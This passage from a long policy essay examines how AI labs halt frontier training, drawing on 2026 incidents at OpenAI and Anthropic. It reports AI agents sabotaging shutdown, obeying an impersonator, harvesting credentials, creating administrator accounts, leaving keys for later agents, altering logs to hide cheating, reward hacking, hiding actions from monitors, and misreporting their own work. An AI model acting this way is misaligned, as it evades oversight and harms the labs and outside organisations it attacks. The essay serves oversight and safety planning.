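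Sabotage is a more serious worry. An employee working for a rival or a foreign government could stop runs while claiming to be concerned about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. A saboteur could still order a shorter halt every day, so a lab would also need a way to suspend someone's power to halt. The person's own manager should not make that decision, because a manager could use it to silence a critic.

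Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a weaker version, in which staff can only request a halt and the audit or risk team must review the request quickly. This prevents most sabotage, but it is safe only if the danger develops more slowly than the review. She notes that some researchers think an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls the idea speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and concludes that the most cautious policy is to let any staff member order an immediate halt.

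Models could exploit either arrangement. If one person holds the power, a model could avoid a halt by misleading only that person. If everyone holds it, the model would have to mislead everyone who sees the evidence, but it could disrupt a rival project by alarming just one person. An unnecessary halt would set the lab back an hour, while preventing a necessary one could do far more harm, so the risk of manipulation is on balance a reason to share the power widely.

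### Protection for the person who stops work

Employees will not order a halt if they expect to be punished for it, however many of them have the authority. AI workers have had reason to fear punishment. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

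Most existing protection covers people who report a danger. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities or a responsible manager about company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law also requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, but it gives nobody a right to stop a training run. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated anti-retaliation policy, with more ways to report a breach of its scaling policy and a way to ask informally whether something counts as one. But the scaling policy rarely requires a halt, so an employee could think a run is dangerous without being able to point to a broken rule.

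Reporting rules can also require too much certainty. The federal law that protects government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this would be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they might come. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

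A lab could apply that test to halts by protecting anyone who stopped work in good faith, even if the alarm proved false, and punishing only those who knew there was no danger. A promise that didn't cover mistakes would protect few people, because nearly all halts will look unnecessary afterwards.

For disputes that outlast the emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the process that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for its own staff. A three-person panel with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the disagreement and decides it. She would let the employee appeal, and would also let someone else present the case so that the employee stays anonymous. Most agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it has often deterred people from using such channels. She prefers a process that ends in a decision to one that only informs leaders of an objection,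 because agencies generally use the former for technical disagreements, and the most important disputes in an AI project would probably be about unsafe models. The person who orders a halt could also stay anonymous to the project's managers, though the duty contact would know who gave the order.

### An outsider with the power to stop

At American rocket ranges, the power to end a flight has traditionally belonged to someone outside the project. A range safety officer watched each rocket's path and destroyed the rocket if it threatened populated areas. The officer worked for the range, which answered to the military, and not for the company or agency that owned the rocket. In Second Thoughts, Newman recommends giving the power to shut down an AI to a similarly independent party, probably a government body.

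The range safety officer's task was easier in one respect, because he compared the rocket's position with lines drawn on a map before launch. Since 2017, many rockets have carried computers that make the same comparison and destroy the rocket without him if it crosses one. Nobody can yet draw such a line for an AI model, so an outsider at a lab would have to interpret the same ambiguous logs as the staff, with less knowledge of the system.

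*Who Can Say No?* proposes placing a supervisory team inside each lab, with the same access to information as an employee. One member could stop a short list of actions and would not report to the chief executive. All participating labs would pay the team's wages through a common fund, so that no lab could punish its own supervisors by cutting their pay. The paper found no lab that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions. The paper presents its examples from other industries as illustrations, not as evidence that the idea would work for AI.

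Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who would have similar access but no power to stop anything. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, dismissed the idea in an interview that The Indian Express (2026) summarised, comparing it to expecting cult members to report objectively on their cult. Funding the evaluators from outside the labs would answer part of his objection, but they could still come to share their colleagues' assumptions after months in the same office.

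Outsiders with power may also hesitate to use it. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An official who stopped a leading lab's work would face many of the same pressures as its chief executive, along with complaints that she had helped a foreign competitor. And governments can stop the wrong thing, as Anthropic argued when the US government restricted its models in June.

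Some lab leaders now want outsiders to have more power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that most labs have ways to shut their systems down and that lawmakers may need to require them. Amodei has since proposed letting regulators block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release, Mathur reports. A regulator who reviews a lab's plans before training starts can refuse permission, but probably won't be available when a run goes wrong at night. An employee could order a halt for the first hour, and an outside supervisor with staff on call could then decide whether to extend it. This would take the decision to extend away from the executives who lose most by stopping.

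## What is stopped, in what order and how fast

An employee who orders a halt has to specify what to stop. "Stop the model" is too vague, because a frontier model exists as many running copies and saved files. Different teams, and sometimes different companies, control these copies and files.

### What a halt order may have to reach

The table lists eight things that a halt may have to cover, the first step for each, and what that step can miss.

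| What to stop | First step | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | End the job | Agents that the run started, or a program that restarts failed jobs |
| Evaluations | End tests in progress and block new ones | The same test under another team's control |
| Agents at work inside the lab | End their sessions | Tasks they have scheduled and messages they have sent |
| Public services | Refuse requests to the model | Products that use the model under another name |
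| Copies at cloud partners | Ask the partner to cut access | Services that the lab's contact there does not manage |
| Derivative models | Stop training and using them | Models that nobody recorded as derivatives |
| Saved checkpoints | Restrict access to the files | Copies that researchers made for their own experiments |
| Agents' access rights | Cancel their passwords and digital keys | Keys that an agent has copied or made for itself |

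A derivative model is one that a lab has made from another, by training its weights further or by teaching a new model to imitate the original's answers. If the original has learned to get around security controls, its derivatives may have too.

Few halts need to cover the whole list. If a test flags one training run and nothing else looks wrong, staff can stop that run alone. If a model has broken out of a sandbox, they should assume that every copy of it could do the same, and probably that closely related models could too.

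### Why the list has to exist beforehand

Newman's imagined engineer, trying to switch off GPT-4, would have lost time looking for copies that nobody had catalogued. A shutdown can also be reversed by accident, as happened when Microsoft's testers put the withdrawn chatbot Tay back on Twitter in March 2016. According to Second Thoughts, Tay was soon posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again and made the account private.

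The first shutdown evidently left a test copy with access to the public account. If Microsoft had kept a list of the accounts Tay could use, staff could have cancelled that access on the first day.

For each copy of a model, the inventory should list where it runs, who can stop it, who fills in for that person, and what work depends on it. Staff also need to search the list in several ways, because trouble may come from one test run on several models or from one model used in several tests. In August 2026, OpenAI was building a tool to halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or particular test, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

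A list that people update by hand soon goes out of date. A lab could instead block any job from loading a model's weights until someone has registered the job. The list would still miss copies held elsewhere, so staff would have to check regularly with cloud partners.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes simple, sequenced, networked and distributed stops. A simple stop, such as an escalator's, takes effect at once and is usually safe. A simple stop is enough for a pretraining run.

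Trained staff must shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power abruptly can cause a leak or explosion. A lab faces a similar problem when an agent is halfway through updating the lab's software. Ending the session at once may leave the software broken, but letting the agent finish gives it more time to do damage. If staff suspect that the agent is dangerous, they should usually accept the risk of broken software.

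Trains share track, so halting one changes what the others can safely do. Perez calls this a networked stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, when a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Similarly, when a lab switches off a public AI service, other companies' programs that rely on it stop working, and those companies need a warning.

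AI agents that use tools with little supervision need a distributed stop, because no single company controls the whole system and a halt in one place may leave the rest running. The agents may also work around the halt. Perez cites an experiment with thirteen models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. That experiment was artificial. In another set of tests, which used realistic and harmless scenarios, models misbehaved about 16% of the time when the scenario was about resisting shutdown, one of the lowest rates in the set.

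Agents can also obey orders from people who have no authority over them. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. A lab should therefore stop an agent by cutting off its access from outside, using a control that checks who gave the order.

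### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is one in which a stopped system can remain without causing further harm. Reaching it doesn't always mean stopping as soon as possible. On modern British trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations does not apply the brakes. The driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

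A stopped system can also become dangerous again. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

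The firefighters did not know that the equipment they had switched off was all that kept the train from moving. Responders at a lab could make the same mistake by first shutting down the machines that run the software blocking agents from the internet.

A halted model is in a safe state when no copy is running, no scheduled job will start one, the agents' passwords and keys have stopped working, and only a few named people can load the weights. Staff should keep the network barriers and monitoring on until they have confirmed all four conditions.

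### OpenAI's response in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop an experimental model used only for internal research. Agents running this model had carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face ended the attack itself, without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. The table gives the later steps from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

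| Date | What happened | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems | – |
| July 19, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and blocks all new runs of the test | 1 day |
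| By July 23 | Staff report all work with the model's family shut down and lock its weights | 4 days |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| July 29 | Staff find another checkpoint from the family and shut it down | 10 days |

The attack on Hugging Face was already over, but agents did more damage in the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the test. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. The alert had not identified the test as the source, and staff only made the connection later. An inventory linking each internal account to the jobs using it might have shortened the search.

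OpenAI had a better chance to act on June 27, two weeks before the attack. A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. After the service failed in early July, responders took it offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials, but the leaders of incident response still did not know how important the messages were. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

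The later dates show how hard it is to know that a shutdown is complete. OpenAI does not explain what still had to stop on July 25 if staff had shut down all work with the model's family by July 23. The checkpoint that turned up on July 29 had received little use, and a little-used copy is easy to overlook. OpenAI reports no harm from it. But one forgotten copy of a more dangerous model could undo the halt, as in Newman's short story, where an engineer shuts down the agents' shared store of knowledge but forgets a second copy that staff use for testing.

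Staff should confirm a reported shutdown independently. They can scan storage for the model's files and look for unregistered jobs on the lab's chips. They should repeat the search several days later, because the last checkpoint of a model family at OpenAI was found six days after the family had supposedly been shut down.

### Why the order matters

OpenAI first stopped only the test. This was a reasonable way to end the activity that staff could see, but the model, which had attacked another company, stayed in use elsewhere for several days before OpenAI stopped it there too. OpenAI later found that a training run behind the model had made it increasingly likely to probe its surroundings for weaknesses, a tendency that stopping one test could not remove.

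Responders also have to preserve evidence before they clean up. OpenAI's agents had stored files in an account on another company's platform. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had saved from that account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. If responders had deleted the files before saving copies, the connection would have been harder to make.

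Wiping a server removes anything an agent has hidden on it, but can also destroy the records of what the agent did. Agents may also tamper with records. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from the programs that graded them. The attempts it found did not change the logs that its monitors and graders read. A lab should keep such logs where agents can't write to them.

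Another reason for a fixed order is that agents can leave each other ways back in. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage. With this key, they could create new administrator passes at any time, so deleting their accounts would not have kept them out. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

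One order that fits these constraints is:

1. Cut the suspect jobs off from the internet and from other internal systems, but keep monitoring them.
2. Copy the logs and the contents of the machines.
3. End the running copies and block new ones.
4. Replace any keys the agents could have seen, then delete the accounts they made.
5. Stop the model's training, then lock its weights, checkpoints and derivatives.
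6. Search for anything left over.

Cutting the connections first limits the harm while leaving the machines as they are for investigators. If agents are still causing damage, staff should end the running copies at once, even if they lose some evidence. At a large lab, several teams could work on different steps at the same time, as long as nobody wipes a machine before someone has copied it.

OpenAI moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed them from where researchers had been using them. Deleting the weights would have ruled out theft or an accidental restart, but prevented investigators from testing the model later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outside experts estimated the computing power for the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million.

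### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI announced a limit on how long staff can spend deciding whether to stop. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

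The longest time to a pause under the rule is:

time for the monitor to notice + 30 minutes + 30 minutes + time to stop

OpenAI sets no limit on how long the monitor can take to notice a problem. Its Control Room tool has since made the final step very short.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since August 7, the monitoring has also covered any other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI previously monitored mainly internal use and large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not cover every training run and evaluation in which models used tools.

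OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If a lab monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, the total would rise by about 10%. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall increase.

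The new rule's main advantage is that staff no longer have to decide whether a confirmed breach is bad enough to justify stopping. On June 27, OpenAI's responders confirmed that the suspicious activity was real but let the test continue. Under the new rule, a confirmed alarm leads to a pause if the monitoring system rates the breach as serious enough.

If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert and staff had known which test to pause, they would have paused it by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it made this claim after studying the attack, when it already knew what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of behaviour.

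An hour may still be too long. On July 19, agents took full control of one of OpenAI's cloud servers, and 49 minutes later an agent created a new administrator account. A lab could pause the individual agent as soon as the monitor flags it, and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to stop anything else. OpenAI has already built a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and alert the employee using it, who can let the agent continue after a false alarm. This is quick, but the employee making that decision is also waiting for the agent to finish.

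The rule also depends on people answering their pagers and then doing what OpenAI "expects". In August, OpenAI was working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded within a short time. The 1898 railway rules applied the same principle. A driver who set off a warning charge had to stop his train and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a sign of danger. Many chemical plants use safety systems that shut down the process if the systems themselves lose power. A lab could give agents passwords that expire every few minutes unless the monitoring system renews them, so that the agents would lose access if the monitoring failed.

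### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a different kind of halt. Both products used the same model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on June 9, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, including companies that defend computer networks.

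On June 12, US officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. Eastern, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, a source at Anthropic told Axios. The source said officials cited a national security threat but gave no details.

The formal written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order's ban on foreign nationals covered those employed by Anthropic. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the call and just over four and a half after the order. The published accounts do not show how much of this time Anthropic spent arguing with officials and how much it needed to switch off the service.

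A lab can withdraw a public service faster than it can find every research copy of a model. Anthropic needed only to stop answering requests, while OpenAI had to find copies in training, testing and storage, which took ten days. But after withdrawing a service, a lab still has the weights and can keep training the model or using it internally unless it stops that work separately.

Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it kept its other models available. A lab could prepare for narrower orders by recording which customers it has verified and which of them run essential services. Checking nationality would mean collecting sensitive information from a great many people, so a lab might reasonably choose not to prepare for orders based on nationality.

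The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos by June 26 and lifted the controls on both products on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, after a suspension that McCann (2026) puts at 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. The restoration covered Anthropic's own app and programming tools and involved cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Google's, so an order to halt a public model has to reach those platforms too.

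During a halt, a lab could withdraw a model less disruptively by sending all its requests to a weaker model, as the filters in Fable already did with some requests. Customers' programs would keep working, though less well. Staff would need to test this beforehand, because a program built for the stronger model may make serious mistakes with the weaker one.

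## What happens after the halt and who may end it

Once the suspect copies have stopped, the lab still has a model on its disks that it doesn't understand. Staff have to secure the weights, preserve the evidence, work out what the model can do and tell the people affected. Meanwhile, the lab has to find other work for its researchers and chips, and someone has to decide whether the halted work restarts.

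### From a stopped model to an explanation

Whoever locks the weights should also keep the earlier checkpoints, because the lab may want to resume from one of them. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) during RL training. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward intended to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these behaviours. A lab can do this only if it saves checkpoints often and can tell when a behaviour began.

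Responders need to copy whatever the agents left behind, then remove it from live systems before anything restarts, because a restarted model can use tools left by a model that the lab has already shut down. In July, OpenAI's agents left a signing key in shared storage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the model that later found and used the key belonged to the same family as Astra, while a different research model had driven most of the Hugging Face attack.

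Finding out what a model can do may take much longer than the first halt. OpenAI had concluded by August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, but it did not confirm that capability until September 1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a further expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took effect when a hardened browser opened a single file.

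Staff can't run such tests without running the suspect model, so a halt order needs an exception for examining it under strict containment. Staff can first check the containment with a method Anthropic recommends to outside testers. The testers ask the model to escape from the sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The model has no internet access, the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one, and people watch closely throughout.

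Investigators also want to know why the model misbehaved. Anthropic suspected that cheating in training had contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To test this, it trained a model on 80 RL environments (tasks paired with a way of scoring them) that models had exploited or could exploit. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. None of the public models that Anthropic ran through the same simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that cheating caused the real incidents, and Anthropic thinks other causes were involved too.

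### Who has to be told, and how soon

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As amended in early 2026, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, companies can voluntarily follow a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm and run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

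| Rules | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
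| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These rules generally do not require a developer to report a surprising capability as an incident if it has harmed nobody. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke such deception. If a model shows exceptional hacking ability in an evaluation and does nothing else, the developer has no incident to report.

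The authorities may still hear about the model by slower routes. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the EU code, a company should update its safety report on a released model if new capabilities undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. So a lab that halts work because of an alarming test on an unreleased model could probably keep quiet for weeks or months without breaking these rules. OpenAI made its announcement about Astra much sooner, a day after reaching its conclusion.

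Internal models also get less attention in the companies' own compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models, and to internal ones only in cases where they might get around oversight. Many emergency halts will involve models that nobody outside the lab has used.

Near misses mostly fall outside the rules as well. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants OpenAI to count any forbidden attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Reports of such attempts would be more useful to other labs than reports of completed attacks, since they would arrive before the damage.

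The Medicare case shows how much time can pass before the government learns of even an actual incident. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access. OpenAI took at least 44 days to find out and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

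OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it learned of the access on or after August 26, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline in any case. But the access probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California law, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or a catastrophe from it. Better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline, which would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the access.

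Reviewing past activity can uncover many more incidents. OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A halt protocol can set its own, shorter deadline for telling the victim, whether or not the lab knows the cause by then. A victim who hears early can change passwords and compare logs while the lab is still investigating.

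### What staff and chips do in the meantime

A halt changes the working lives of the people who build frontier models more than anyone else's. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these researchers will resist a pause or leave for a competitor. They often have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they can rally colleagues against the decision, as OpenAI's staff did when the board dismissed Altman. If they leave, their skills and inside knowledge speed up a lab that has not paused. A lab that expects this has a strong reason not to pause.

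The post is about a long pause rather than a halt of a few days, and its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the labs govern themselves. Its suggestions could still help a halt protocol reduce the disruption to staff. The author suggests that a lab warn staff when a pause looks likely within the next year, perhaps using an internal prediction market in which employees bet on it. The lab would also keep an up-to-date plan for reorganising its teams and offer paid leave to anyone unhappy with the new work.

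Readers of the post also suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if the lab stops its usual work. Detailed plans for these roles may not be usable, because the most useful work depends on what caused the pause. Another suggestion was to pay employees mainly in cash, or buy back their shares, so that they don't lose a lot of money when the company stops building stronger models.

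These remedies address different problems. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million in shares and expects a long pause to cut their value by a quarter. She stands to lose $1 million, which gives her a reason to fight the pause. But if she already owns the shares, leaving won't recover the money. She would join a rival for the pay and the work on offer there. Cash pay should therefore mainly reduce resistance inside the lab, while interesting projects and paid leave should keep people from going. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so labs there have to rely largely on persuasion.

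The reader who suggested pause roles doubted that a large company could move much of its workforce to safety work within days or weeks. Anthropic did something close to this in the spring of 2026, though with time to plan. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining or RL to safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. With exit criteria, people also know what they have to do to return to their normal jobs, which is probably easier to accept than a pause of unknown length.

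Researchers don't all oppose stopping, either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that its own researchers had raised.

Leaders are also under pressure because the lab pays for its chips even when they are idle. In August, OpenAI used part of its capacity for smaller training runs and tests to show whether its safeguards worked. During its September pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems. Such work uses the chips and produces evidence for deciding whether to restart. Staff should use an older or weaker model for it where they can, because the halt was supposed to contain the danger of a capable model searching for ways out of a sandbox.

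### Three rules for restarting

The simplest rule ends a halt after a fixed time. Nobody has to argue about evidence, and staff can plan around the date. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for research works this way, though it is a routine precaution rather than a response to an incident. The weakness of this rule is that the model may be no safer when the time runs out.

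Under a second rule, the halt ends when staff have completed a list of fixes. The restart then depends on work that somebody can check, such as closing a gap in the network or adding a monitor. But engineers can only list problems they have found. If a model escaped through one faulty setting, fixing that setting gives little evidence about whether the others are safe.

The most demanding rule requires a safety case, approved by people who did not build the model. The team has to explain why the activity as a whole is safe enough, and reviewers can reject the argument even if every item on a checklist is complete. This takes more time, and the reviewers need to know enough to find flaws in the argument.

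The rules also differ in who has to make the case. Under a fixed time limit, anyone who wants the halt to continue has to argue for it, while a safety case puts the burden on those who want to restart, just as NASA's launch reviews were supposed to put it on those who wanted to launch. According to thezvi, Sean Heelan complained that OpenAI started from the position that RL training must go on while the company tried to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks training should happen only if the lab can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other people's systems.

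### What the labs required in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped substantial work in 2026 and later restarted most of it. The table gives what they published about the conditions.

| Work stopped | What happened before it resumed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models intended for release | Hardening of research systems and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
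| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements, with smaller runs to gather evidence | Started again on August 28 |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Attacks on its own systems by AI agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown tools | Resumed on October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing; OpenAI abandoned the release | Further RL planned on the same base model |
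| Anthropic's cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Real-time detection of escape attempts, stronger sandboxes, new practices for outside testers | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | A similar detector, and manual review for some | Most resumed after several weeks |

Nearly all of these restarts followed a list of fixes. As far as outsiders can tell, even OpenAI's two-week pause had no length set in advance, because the company gave the length only after the pause ended. OpenAI explained on August 18 that it had reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and that some needed further changes first.

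OpenAI set a higher standard for its largest run. Before going ahead, it wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood the range of its models' abilities, Forlini reported. OpenAI restarted the run ten days after that briefing, saying that the new requirements were in place. It did not publish what test result would have kept the run stopped.

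OpenAI did publish some evidence about Astra. In one test, it gave models its hardest hacking tasks and left a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaved better in one situation that OpenAI already knew about. Three weeks after the large run restarted, a different weakness let a model in training reach the internet, which led to the September pause. That model may have been part of another run, but the August fixes had not made OpenAI's training systems secure.

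The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI announced its end on October 23, about three weeks after training resumed. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that led to the pause to September 2, but other accounts give September 20, which fits an 11-day pause ending on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

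These tests were much better than waiting for a set date, because the attackers kept looking for problems that nobody had listed. Still, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A difficult route, or one that would set off an alarm, could remain. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified this.

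GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models, although the news about it came days after the pause began. thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

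Comparing a model with its predecessor gives reviewers a clear standard, and here it led OpenAI to give up a flagship release. But the standard is too weak for a halt on its own. If a new model misbehaves as often as the old one but is much better at breaking into networks, it can do more harm each time.

Anthropic published the more detailed conditions for resuming work. Its detector for escape attempts blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company stopped its own tests of unreleased models only briefly, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). External cyber evaluations resumed under new practices, including a check before every test that the sandbox is sealed. At the end of August, some high-risk RL environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated detector.

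Anthropic had already tried a stricter version of the same approach. In April it froze changes to the RL environments it used for its main models for about a month, flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone trained on it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. A lab can also complete its whole list and still overlook a kind of work. The spring security effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had occurred.

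Neither company named the person or committee that approved the restart in its posts on these pauses. Their published policies suggest who probably decided, but not whether anyone argued for staying stopped. Responsibility for ending a halt can be clearer when an outsider imposes it. The US government had to lift its controls before Anthropic could finish bringing back Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI developing ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards.

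### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

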